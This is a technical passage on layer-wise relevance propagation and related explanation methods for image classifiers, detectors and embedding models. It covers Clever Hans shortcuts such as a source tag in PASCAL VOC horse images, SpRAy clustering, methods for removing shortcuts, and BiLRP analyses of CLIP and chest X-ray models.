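Removing the tag shows that the model needed it to recognise this horse, while inserting it shows that the tag is enough even without a horse, at least on a meadow. Horses often stand on grass, so the same tag might have less effect on a car in a city street. The deep network is a useful control because its prediction and map stayed the same without the tag, so the edit had not damaged the picture in a way that would confuse any classifier. Another easy control is to erase a patch of the same size in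 a different corner.

The tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse images, in both the training and the test data. The Fisher-vector model found a considerably larger share of the horses in test images with the tag than in those without it, while the tag had little effect on the deep network. The tag is a shortcut, a feature that gives right answers on the available data for a wrong reason. LRP researchers call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues.

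The usual accuracy figures did not reveal the reliance on the tag, because the test images had the same tag as the training images and relying on it helped with both. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain a class above those that don't, was 80.5% on horses for the Fisher-vector model and 81.6% for the deep network. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tag.

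The 2016 paper reports that removing the tag completely changed the Fisher-vector map, while the 2019 paper reports that the relevance vanished at the tag and stayed the same elsewhere. This discrepancy doesn't affect the case for the shortcut, because the evidence for it is the change in the prediction.

### Relevance inside and outside the object

PASCAL VOC comes with a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object. Lapuschkin and colleagues used these boxes to measure how much each model relied on the surroundings:

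μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the boxes) / (average relevance per pixel inside the boxes)

The 2019 version counts only pixels with positive relevance. The table gives μ for some of the classes, with average precision for comparison.

| Class | μ, Fisher vectors | μ, deep network | Precision, Fisher vectors | Precision, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 | 70.9% | 77.2% |
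| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| Bird | 0.61 | 0.17 | 45.9% | 80.8% |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 | 49.3% | 49.5% |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 | 81.0% | 86.3% |
| Average of all 20 classes | 0.43 | 0.30 | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The ratio μ compares relevance per unit area outside and inside the box, so a value below 1 doesn't mean that the model relied mostly on the object. For example, if μ = 0.4 and the box covers 20% of the image, the surroundings receive 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 units of relevance for every 0.2 inside the box, or 62% of the total.

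The Fisher-vector model had the higher ratio in 12 of the 20 classes. The deep network had the higher ratio in several others, including chairs and sofas, which often appear together in cluttered rooms. Some of the difference may also come from the propagation rules, because only the Fisher-vector maps spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which pushes some of it across the edge of the box.

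Averaging over a class can hide a shortcut that is obvious in a single map. For example, the ratio would not have revealed the source tag. The Fisher-vector model's value for horses is 0.40, slightly below the model's average, presumably because four fifths of the horse images have no tag and a tag can lie inside the box of a large horse.

Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that Fisher vectors make up for their lack of depth by using context, but the two models differed in more than depth. The deep network was trained on many more photographs, and Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper that it had already learned what horses look like from ImageNet classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel". They also point out that the Fisher-vector model builds a separate vector for each of several areas of the image, which makes it easy to learn that a certain corner matters. The experiment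 shows that the two models relied on different evidence, but not how much of the difference was due to depth.

### Negative relevance and the size of the values

Boats have the highest ratio in the table because the Fisher-vector model recognised them by the water. The boats themselves often had negative relevance, since a hull or a sail below the horizon hides part of the water. A person who blocked the view of the water also received negative relevance. When the team tested both models on an image of a shipwreck on land, the deep network still detected evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck, while the Fisher-vector model detected strong evidence against one and predicted "aeroplane".

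Here, a map of absolute values would have highlighted the boats along with the water, and a viewer could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model recognised boats by their shape. The sign of the relevance can also show that a suspected shortcut did not support the explained class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes a map of a photograph from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, in which a bold watermark stands out. The watermark's relevance is negative, so unlike the horse tag, it counted against the explained class and may have caused a wrong answer.

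Relevance values can mislead when an image contains two classes that cover areas of different sizes. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which compares explanation methods on overhead images of land, gives the example of farmland and a smaller built-up area. Conservation makes the total relevance of each map equal to the class score. If both classes score 10 and one covers 10,000 pixels while the other covers 1,000, the average relevance is 0.001 per pixel in the first area and 0.01 in the second. The larger area looks ten times fainter although its total relevance is the same. Scaling each map separately removes the visual difference, but the same colour then stands for different relevance values in the two maps.

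### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

When the Fisher-vector model classified sheep, LRP assigned positive relevance to the wool and the grass, and negative relevance to a human face in the picture. For the deep network, the relevance followed the border of the animal. Lapuschkin and colleagues inferred that the first model used the texture of the wool and the second used the shape of the sheep. This is plausible, especially as the deep network received images at a lower resolution, in which wool is hard to make out. But the maps don't establish it, because a relevance map assigns only one number to each location, which doesn't distinguish between the properties the model could have used there. The Fisher-vector model could have used the colour or brightness of the wool, and the deep network could have used the change from white to green at the border.

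Further edits can separate these properties by changing one at a time. Converting the photograph to grey tests colour. Cutting the sheep into small tiles and shuffling them within its outline destroys most of the inner structure but preserves much of the fine texture. Filling the outline with another material replaces the texture but mostly keeps the shape. The horse tag raises the same problem, because the model might have responded to the letters, their contrast with the background or their position. Moving the tag to the top-right corner would test the effect of position.

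More recent work traces the evidence further into the network. Gibaru and Nyiri took 200 annotated photographs of cats and dogs and traced the relevance of the head and the body separately back through VGG-16. The relevance of each passed through largely different channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same feature at different places in the image. This shows which internal features carry the evidence from a region, but someone still has to find out what each channel detects. Methods that assign relevance to whole concepts build on this approach.

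### Newer networks

In the same photographs, the head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body. This agrees with the 2016 summary by Samek and colleagues, who found that GoogleNet concentrated on the faces of animals more than the shallower CaffeNet did. They took this as a sign that GoogleNet was better at focusing on the relevant information.

The result for heads depends partly on the propagation rules. Gibaru and Nyiri obtained it with α = 1 and β = 0 and with a new rule of their own. On VGG-16, maps made with α = 1 and β = 0 barely differ between classes, so they can't show that the network used the head to tell two breeds of dog apart. Showing that would require a contrastive map and an edit of the head in the image.

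Rules that work on older networks may also fail on newer ones. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 no longer conserved the output on ConvNeXt-Tiny, which has negative hidden values. The new rule assigns more of a neuron's relevance to its positive contributions the closer the neuron's value is to the largest in its layer. It conserved the output and had the best perturbation score of the rules Gibaru and Nyiri tried.

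### Faces and brain scans

Arbabzadeh and colleagues applied LRP to photographs of faces in 2016 to show which features a network associated with age, happiness and attractiveness. The resulting heatmaps are hard to judge by eye because, when a face fills most of the picture, nearly any map will highlight facial features, even one from a network that has learned little about age. Tests on faces therefore also need edited photographs, such as ones with the skin smoothed and the hair unchanged.

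The same difficulty arises with brain scans, where researchers have studied it much more thoroughly. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) tested LRP and several other methods on about 45,000 scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained three-dimensional versions of ResNet-50, a common image network, to predict measurements of single brain regions, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. They first processed each measurement to make it depend as specifically as possible on its own region. To check this, they removed the region from the scans, and prediction accuracy fell to almost nothing. Unlike most tests with a known answer, this one explained predictions on real, unaltered images.

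The team also built artificial diseases from several regions and trained networks to predict the amount of white matter damage, for which they had a mask of each person's lesions. LRP often assigned high relevance to regions unrelated to the task. These false patterns were widespread, often appeared on both sides of the brain, and persisted under several sets of LRP rules. Grad-CAM often missed the right region. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input, consistently located the evidence well.

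On ImageNet photographs, the same implementations ranked in nearly the reverse order, with LRP and Grad-CAM ahead of SmoothGrad. Siegel and colleagues attribute this to the images, since photographs have distinct objects with sharp edges, while the signal in a brain scan is often faint and spread out. LRP did disproportionately well on large shapes such as the fluid-filled ventricles, which suggests that it responds strongly to contrast. The photograph test is weaker than the brain scan test because it assumes that the network relied on the object, which can be false, as in the horse tag example.

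Part of the gap may arise because the methods measure different things. LRP divides up the whole predicted value, including any part that is similar for everyone, whereas SmoothGrad measures what would change the prediction, which is closer to what the benchmark tests. Some of the scattered relevance might therefore be less wrong than it looks, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know which region distinguishes one patient from another.

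The consequences are clearest in a model that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. The team compared explanation maps for people with multiple sclerosis and healthy people. According to LRP and Excitation Backprop, the ventricles were especially important in the patients. According to SmoothGrad and DeepLift, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, they were less important in the patients than in healthy people. A medical paper could have reported either finding with a convincing explanation.

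The two-against-two split is also less even than it looks, because agreement between LRP and Excitation Backprop is not independent evidence. As Samek and colleagues note, Excitation Backprop uses the same formula as LRP with α = 1 and β = 0. LRP's result for the ventricles is also less trustworthy given its record on the other tasks and its strong response to large shapes.

A plausible map can mislead in two ways. It may misrepresent the model, as *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns about Grad-CAM maps that highlight sensible anatomy. Or it may be accurate for one image while the model has a fault that appears only on other images. The deep network in the PASCAL VOC study had a shortcut for aeroplanes, although it seemed sound next to the Fisher-vector model. People who inspected its maps for all 20 classes missed the shortcut, and the researchers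 found it only by clustering many maps.

In medicine, this is a reason not to replace ordinary validation with maps. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that classed performance and generalizability as essential for AI-based biomarkers and explainability as only recommended. The work of Siegel and colleagues suggests that researchers who want to explain individual scans should first train the same type of network on the same type of scan to predict something whose location they know. They would then use LRP on the real task only if it finds that location.

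## Finding and removing shortcuts across an image collection

A user who checks only a few relevance maps can easily miss a shortcut such as the source tag on the horse photographs. Looking at more maps is slow, and it did not reveal the deep network's shortcut for aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which automatically sorts the maps into groups so that a person only has to inspect a few examples from each.

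### Sorting relevance maps into groups

The user computes a relevance map of the class score for every image of one class, then shrinks each map to the same small grid by summing the relevance within each cell. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

The next step builds a graph in which each map is a point with links to its k most similar maps. They set k to the logarithm of the number of maps, which gives about six neighbours for 500 maps. Let wᵢⱼ be 1 if maps i and j have a link and 0 otherwise, and let dᵢ be the number of links at map i. With W as the table of all wᵢⱼ and D as the table with the dᵢ on its diagonal, the software computes the eigenvalues of

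L = D − W

This matrix, the graph Laplacian, has one eigenvalue of zero for every group of maps that has no link to the rest. Suppose there are four maps, with one link between maps 1 and 2 and another between maps 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two pairs. Real groups are rarely so separate. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between maps 2 and 3 changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. There is now only one exact zero, but the jump after the second value still indicates two groups. This jump is the eigengap. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalized version of L, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.)

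A standard clustering algorithm then uses the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues to assign each map to a group. The user looks at some maps from each group and decides whether the model's strategy there is sound, since the calculation cannot determine this.

### What the groups revealed

The eigenvalues for the Fisher-vector model's horse maps jumped after the third and fourth values. In one group of maps, the relevance was on horses and riders, and in another it was on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two groups, it was on the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. The tag probably forms two groups because SpRAy compares where the relevance lies, and shrinking photographs of different shapes to the same grid puts the tag in different places.

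The deep network's maps for horses formed a single group. The horse photographs also formed a single group when the team clustered them without maps, so clustering the images alone would have missed the tag.

The second-smallest eigenvalue also gives a rough order for inspecting the classes, lowest first, because a low value means that a class's relevance maps separate almost completely into groups. For the Fisher-vector model, this order put horses first and boats second, and the model had a real fault on both classes.

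Both models found horses more reliably in images with hurdles, but the deep network's relevance lay on the horse and the rider's knees. Horses at hurdles are usually in mid-jump and facing the camera, and this pose rather than the hurdle seems to have made them easy to recognise. The error rates alone would have suggested that both models had learned to use hurdles, so the relevance maps are needed as well.

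For aeroplanes, the deep network's eigenvalues had several large gaps. In one small group of images, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had scaled each photograph and filled the missing strips by copying the pixels at its border. In photographs of planes in flight, this produced bands of even blue, which the network had apparently learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane.

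Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by filling the strips in other ways. On aeroplane images, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, random noise the most and uniform sky blue the least. Noise alone would be weak evidence, because it could disrupt any classifier. It is more convincing that sky-blue strips raised the aeroplane score on images without aeroplanes. This effect was larger for strips above and below the picture than for strips at the sides, as the maps had suggested.

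The ratio of relevance outside the bounding boxes to relevance inside them had not revealed the shortcut, because it showed only a weak dependence on the surroundings for the plane class. The network relied mostly on the planes themselves, and the shortcut only added to the score, but a camera pointed at an empty sky could still produce many false alarms.

SpRAy can also group moments in time. Given one relevance map per video frame from a network playing the Atari game Video Pinball, it found groups that matched phases of the game. The network spent about half of the recorded time nudging the table so that the ball repeatedly ran over the same scoring switch. The flippers received no relevance because the network never used them. This strategy wins the video game, but a real pinball machine would detect the tilting and end the turn.

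### From places to channels

SpRAy compares where relevance falls in each image, so it finds a tag in a corner more easily than a fault with no fixed position, such as a colour cast over the whole image. Even when the location is clear, the relevance map doesn't show which property of that region the model used. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) approaches this problem by tracing relevance through individual channels of the network.

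In concept relevance propagation (CRP), the user runs ordinary LRP down to a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one channel, sets that of all others to zero, and continues down to the pixels. In the small network from the background section, LRP-0 assigns relevances of 6 and −1 to the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂. Keeping only h₁ gives input relevances of (4, 2), and keeping only h₂ gives (−2, 1). The two maps add up to (2, 3), the ordinary LRP-0 map. An ordinary relevance map is thus the sum of many channel maps, which CRP separates. The values in each channel map add up to that channel's contribution to the explained score.

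The user still has to find out what a channel detects. For this, Achtibat and colleagues use relevance maximization, which collects the images in which the channel has the most relevance for a given class and crops them to the parts that the channel map highlights. A more common method is to collect the images that activate the channel most, but a channel can be very active without affecting the answer. If the output weight of h₁ were zero, h₁ would still have an activation of 3 but no relevance. With relevance maximization, one channel can have different example images for different classes, depending on how the network uses it.

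The main example is a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The ordinary map highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. This is not very informative, because maps for this network nearly always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the bird. The channel maps show that one channel responds to red spots and another to black eyes, while two channels for dots cover the speckled breast. The dots contributed most to the score, though a person who saw only the ordinary map would probably have named the head. The red-spot channel was also the second most relevant one at the tail, where the bird has a little red that is easy to overlook.

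The channel names are still people's interpretations, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge. Someone chose the name "red spot" after seeing that about a dozen cropped images were all red, but the channel might also respond to a shape that those images share. Recolouring the stripe in the photograph would test the name.

Channels can also help investigate a suspected shortcut. Achtibat and colleagues switch off the channels most relevant to it and check whether the network still recognises the image. They then search for all classes that use a given channel, so a fault found in one class can lead to unsuspected faults in others.

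### Ways to remove a shortcut

The simplest remedy is to correct the data, for example by cropping out the tags, and retrain. This is not always possible, and several methods repair the trained network instead. The descriptions here follow *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, April 2026).

Two of the methods need a direction v in the network's activations that represents the shortcut. The user records activations at a chosen layer for images with and without the unwanted feature. All the images must come from one class, or v will also include the difference between classes. A robust estimate of v is the covariance between the activations and the labels for the unwanted feature, divided by the variance of those labels. When the labels are yes or no, this equals the difference between the average activations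 of the two sets.

Projection, called P-ClArC in the literature, replaces each image's component along v with that of an average clean image. If v has length one and z is the average activation of the clean images, the activations a become

a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

Suppose the first of two channels carries the shortcut and the second carries the real evidence. With v = (1, 0), a = (5, 2) and z = (1, 3), the result is (1, 2), so the shortcut drops to its normal level and the evidence is unchanged. If a poor estimate gives v = (0.6, 0.8) instead, the result is (4.04, 0.72), which keeps most of the shortcut and loses most of the evidence. Projection also affects every image and class, including classes for which the feature is legitimate evidence.

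The penalty method, RR-ClArC, continues training with an extra term in the loss:

loss = classification error + λ · (∇ₐf · v)²

The gradient ∇ₐf describes how the output f changes with the activations, so its product with v measures how much the output would change if the shortcut became slightly stronger. Training penalizes this sensitivity, and λ sets the balance between the penalty and accuracy. Users can limit the penalty to chosen classes.

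Other methods change the training examples or their weights. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a set with equal numbers of images from every combination of class and shortcut. Group DRO continues to train the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations with the largest errors. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each image until the classifier's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. This would happen, for example, if a bolder watermark changed the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" while the mouth stayed the same.

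LRP helps to find the shortcut and, through SpRAy, to label the images that contain it. Of these five methods, all except CFKD need such labels, and none uses relevance in the repair itself.

### A test on nine datasets

Delzer and Bender compared the five methods under deliberately hard conditions. Each task has two classes and one known shortcut.

| Images | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | dark or bright red square | brightness of the background |
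| CelebA Smiling | smiling or not | opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | blond or not | gender |
| Camelyon17 | healthy tissue or breast cancer metastases | colour cast of two hospitals |
| Follicles | early or growing ovarian follicles | size of the follicle |

The first four datasets come in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in one class and 2% in the other have the feature. In the asymmetric version, 50% of one class and 2% of the other have it. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, so the rarest combinations of class and feature have 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles has 1,507 images and is naturally imbalanced, since most early follicles are small and most growing ones are large.

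The researchers trained a ResNet-18 image network from scratch on each dataset. On symmetric Squares, it scored 97.5% on the validation images, which had the same shortcut as the training images, but 51.1% on a balanced test set, which is close to chance.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, the percentage of correct answers in the worst of the four combinations of class and shortcut. The main figures are for methods given the true labels. Figures in brackets are for methods given labels from SpRAy, and appear only where it produced usable ones. The last row is a plain average of the main figures.

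| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | Penalty | Group DRO | Projection | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 (75.2) | 50.3 (49.0) | 37.3 (39.7) | 4.8 (5.0) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 (73.8) | 58.8 (56.0) | 63.0 (32.2) | 50.0 (45.2) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 (12.6) | 4.8 (40.8) | 27.6 (34.6) | 34.1 (18.8) |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
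| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 (34.7) | 75.6 (38.6) | 65.3 (32.2) | 60.5 (57.5) |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 (45.8) | 66.7 (59.3) | 66.7 (66.7) | 70.8 (66.7) |
| Average | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 35.8 |

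With true labels, projection and the penalty improved accuracy on the worst group in all nine datasets. Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally beat the others, and they rank CFKD first because it had the highest average accuracy over the four groups on six datasets. The advantage is less general for the worst group, where projection did no better on average than Group DRO, which uses no explanations.

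With SpRAy's labels instead of true labels, the penalty no longer outperformed Group DRO on average. On the five datasets where SpRAy's labels were available, the penalty's average worst-group accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.4%, while Group DRO's fell from 51.2% to 48.7%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, both projection and the penalty resulted in lower worst-group accuracy than no repair.

CFKD's lead also needs some qualification because, in place of a human expert, it used a second network trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other methods lacked. Bender also helped develop CFKD. Reweighting works best with fresh images, but here it had to reuse training images that the network had mostly memorised. CFKD's failure on asymmetric Camelyon17 is hard to diagnose because only a specialist could judge whether an altered tissue image is realistic.

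### Why the automatic labels fell short

SpRAy labelled Squares almost perfectly. On symmetric Smiling, it put 30 of the non-smiling images in the group with a bold watermark, and only 20% of them belonged there. It gave no labels good enough to use in a repair for either version of Blond or for two others.

SpRAy's earlier success with the source tag came on a different task. The tag was either present or absent, and it appeared in a fifth of the horse images. In the new datasets, SpRAy had to pick out 10 images among 500, and the watermark appeared in every picture at varying opacity.

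SpRAy also found patterns that nobody had planted. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar covering part of the picture, and some CelebA images by background colour. The bar appeared in only one class, so the network may have used it. The study counts these cases as failures because the groups did not match the planted shortcut, but they could be useful to someone auditing an unfamiliar dataset.

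The procedure took far more manual work than its description suggests. The clustering algorithms rarely gave usable groups, so the researchers plotted the maps as points and drew the groups by hand in the program ViRelAy. They computed relevance with CRP at various layers, and the choice of layer mattered most. A middle layer worked best for the simple background in Squares, while a layer near the output usually worked best elsewhere. A good group contains maps that resemble each other and differ from those in other groups. Maps that looked good to people did not necessarily form such groups, and some unattractive ones grouped very well.

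Delzer and Bender knew which shortcut they were looking for and could keep adjusting the settings until it appeared. They doubt that a user without this knowledge would get the same results.

The validation sets were also a problem, because two images per rare group are too few for choosing each repair's settings. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, the chosen penalty model did poorly, although another of the 20 best candidates would have nearly matched the result obtained with true labels. The repair could therefore work despite faulty training labels, but faulty validation labels led to the wrong choice of model. Anyone who can label only a few dozen images by hand should probably start with the validation set.

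### Similarity between two images

The methods so far start from a class score, but many image models are trained without classes. They turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and give similar images similar embeddings. Other people then build classifiers on these embeddings, so a shortcut in the original model can spread to all of them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts with BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. (They also examined anomaly detectors.)

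The explained score is the similarity of the two embeddings, which multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. LRP can divide each entry of an embedding among the pixels of its image. Multiplying the two divisions gives a share for every pair of pixels, one from each image:

Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ Rᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ · R′ⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾

Here Rᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the relevance of pixel i in the first image for entry m, and R′ⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the relevance of pixel j in the second image for the same entry.

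The hidden layer of the small network can serve as an embedding. The input (2, 1) has the embedding (3, 1), and the input (3, 1) has the embedding (4, 2), so their similarity is 3 · 4 + 1 · 2 = 14. LRP-0 divides the first embedding's entries into (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the second's into (3, 1) and (3, −1). The pair of first inputs then gets 2 · 3 + 2 · 3 = 12, the pair of second inputs gets 1 · 1 + (−1) · (−1) = 2, and the mixed pairs get 0, which adds up to 14. Two grids of 20 by 20 cells already have 160,000 pairs, so researchers usually draw only the strongest ones, as lines between the two images.

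Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images. To recreate the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans of patients existed, they combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a COVID-19 collection on GitHub. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's embeddings reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) of 88.6%.

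This figure hid a large difference between the two sources. The classifier was right about every NIH scan, none of which showed COVID-19. On the GitHub scans, its balanced accuracy was 75.2% and its false positive rate was 40%, which together imply that it detected about 90% of the positive cases. That false positive rate is too high for hospital use.

In the BiLRP analysis, the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive scans came largely from text annotations on both images, which may explain the classifier's errors. A classifier that relies on such text would separate the two sources well but perform poorly within the GitHub collection, which matches the observed errors. Other differences between the sources could produce the same pattern, so the error rates alone don't establish the role of the text. Erasing the annotations and recomputing the similarity would test that role directly.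 BiLRP has the advantage of requiring neither the diagnoses nor the origin of the scans, whereas comparing error rates by source requires a record of the source.

Kauffmann and colleagues found similar faults in general-purpose models. CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn to recognise different crops of the same picture, relied on the trucks themselves. For pictures of fish, all three models relied on the people holding them and hardly responded to the fish. Because all three models had the problem with fish but only CLIP relied on the logo, they attribute the faults largely to the training methods rather than the data. CLIP can use text and faces to match a picture to its caption, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins can use a person in the middle of a photograph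 to match two crops.

To measure how much these shortcuts hurt accuracy, they built classifiers for eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. CLIP's accuracy on trucks fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they put a logo on every image. Because only the logo changed, this is the same kind of evidence as adding the source tag to a picture of a car. On fish, they kept only the images with people and rebalanced the classes, and accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins. That result is harder to interpret, because photographs with people may differ in other ways, such as how much of the fish is visible. But an ordinary classifier trained with labels was generally more stable across such changes, which suggests that harder photographs do not fully explain the drop.

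Kauffmann and colleagues repair the embedding model instead of each classifier built on it. In CLIP, they remove the channels of an early layer that respond most strongly to text. Every later classifier then receives embeddings that depend less on text, and needs no labels of its own for the repair. Like projection, this change affects every use of the model, so it would be a poor choice for a task such as reading road signs.

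## Explaining object detection and segmentation

An image classifier produces one set of class scores per photograph, so the user only has to choose a class to explain. An object detector produces a set of class scores for each of many boxes, along with four numbers for each box's position and size. A segmentation network, which outlines objects, produces a set of class scores for every pixel. With a detector or segmentation network, the user must also choose a box or a group of pixels before computing a relevance map. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) adds that a full explanation covers both what the detector found and why it put the box where it did.

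### Choosing a box and a score

The detector described in *SSD* (2015) places default boxes of several shapes and sizes at every position in several of its layers. In one pass, it computes class scores for each box and four offsets that adjust the box's centre, width and height. YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, also needs only one pass and predicts boxes for each cell of a grid. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, *Explaining What Machines See*, 2025).

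These detectors usually find the same object several times. A final step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and discards others that overlap it heavily. Relevance can't pass through this step, so the user has to trace the box that was kept back to the output neurons that produced it. *Explaining YOLO* (Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2022) does this for Grad-CAM on a small YOLO model, and LRP requires the same tracing.

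The simplest way to explain a single box is to start from its class score and set the relevance of every other output to zero. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) does this for YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. If the detector missed an object, the user can pick the discarded box that overlaps it best and start from that box's score for the correct class.

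Some detectors also give each box an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object. In an example from Kirchknopf and colleagues of a correctly detected person, the relevance map for the class score is strongest on the people in the picture, while the map for objectness covers every region where the network detects a possible object. If a detector gives a pedestrian a class probability of 0.95 but misses them because the objectness is only 0.1, the objectness is the score to explain.

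In 2022, Karasmanoglou and colleagues chose a different starting point for YOLOv5. According to *BSED* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2023), the method starts propagation from every output position inside the box where the chosen class has the highest probability, so it explains a class within an area rather than a single detection. In one example, other cars inside the target car's box received as much relevance as the target. Kuroki and Yamasaki count this against the method, but it follows from the starting point and would happen even with perfect propagation rules.

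For a segmentation network, the relevance of input pixel i is a weighted sum over the output pixels j:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ · Rᵢ⁽ʲ⁾

Here Rᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the relevance of input pixel i for output pixel j. Placing all the weights at the output and propagating once gives the same sum as running a separate pass for each output pixel. Dreyer and colleagues start with a relevance of 1 at every pixel where the chosen class has the highest score and 0 everywhere else. Keeping the 1s only at the pixels on a bus's wheels, for example, explains the prediction for the wheels alone.

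Setting each pixel's starting relevance to 1 gives every pixel the same influence, however confident the network is. Two pixels with scores of 8 and 2 each get half of the relevance, instead of the 80% and 20% they would get if relevance started from the scores. The total relevance conserved is then the number of pixels instead of the sum of their scores.

Dreyer and colleagues mostly use the propagation rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in the convolutional layers, and in the first layer they spread each neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs. They also test LRP-gamma, which can fail when a neuron's total input is negative. For example, if the contributions are 4 and −5 and γ is 0.25, a common default, the denominator is −1 + 0.25 · 4 = 0. They therefore favour the negative contributions at such neurons, which changes the denominator to −1 − 0.25 · 5 = −2.25.

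### Separating competing classes

In *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector*, Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues (2019) found that ordinary LRP maps for SSD hardly depended on the class being explained. With α = 1 and β = 0, the "dog" map for a detected dog looked almost the same as the "cat" map. The same averaging effect made VGG-16's maps for two classes nearly identical.

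Their remedy is contrastive relevance propagation, which shares the abbreviation CRP with concept relevance propagation but is a different method. The user starts with a relevance of 1 at the target class and propagates it down to the layer of features that feeds the class scores. The user then does the same for every other class, subtracts the average of those results from the target's relevance, and propagates the difference down to the pixels with α = 1 and β = 0. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already proposed a contrastive form of LRP for ordinary classifiers.

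The small network from the background section shows the effect. Its two outputs are 2h₁ − h₂ and h₁ + h₂, and its inputs are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. With a starting relevance of 1, the first output sends (1, 0) to the hidden neurons and the second sends (0.75, 0.25). Propagating these to the inputs gives the ordinary maps, (0.67, 0.33) and (0.75, 0.25), which rank x₁ first for both classes. Subtracting the second class's hidden relevance from the first's gives (0.25, −0.25), which becomes (−0.08, 0.08) at the inputs. This contrast shows that x₂ supports the first class more than the second and that x₁ does the opposite, which neither ordinary map reveals.

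The contrastive values add up to zero because both propagations start with 1. This fits Tsunakawa and colleagues' observation that the relevance was spread almost symmetrically around zero. Starting both with 1 also means that the map compares how two classes distribute their relevance, regardless of how high they score. If one class scored twice as high as another from the same features in the same proportions, the map would be blank. Starting from the actual scores instead gives the values (0.33, 0.67) from the background section, where x₁ counts in favour of the first class.

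Tsunakawa and colleagues examined a dog that SSD had labelled as a sheep and drew contrastive maps for both classes. Each map subtracts the average relevance over all other classes, many of which were never plausible. Subtracting the relevance for "dog" alone would show more directly why the detector preferred "sheep". The examples in their conference talk are individual pictures, which illustrate the method but can't show how often it identifies the real cause of an error.

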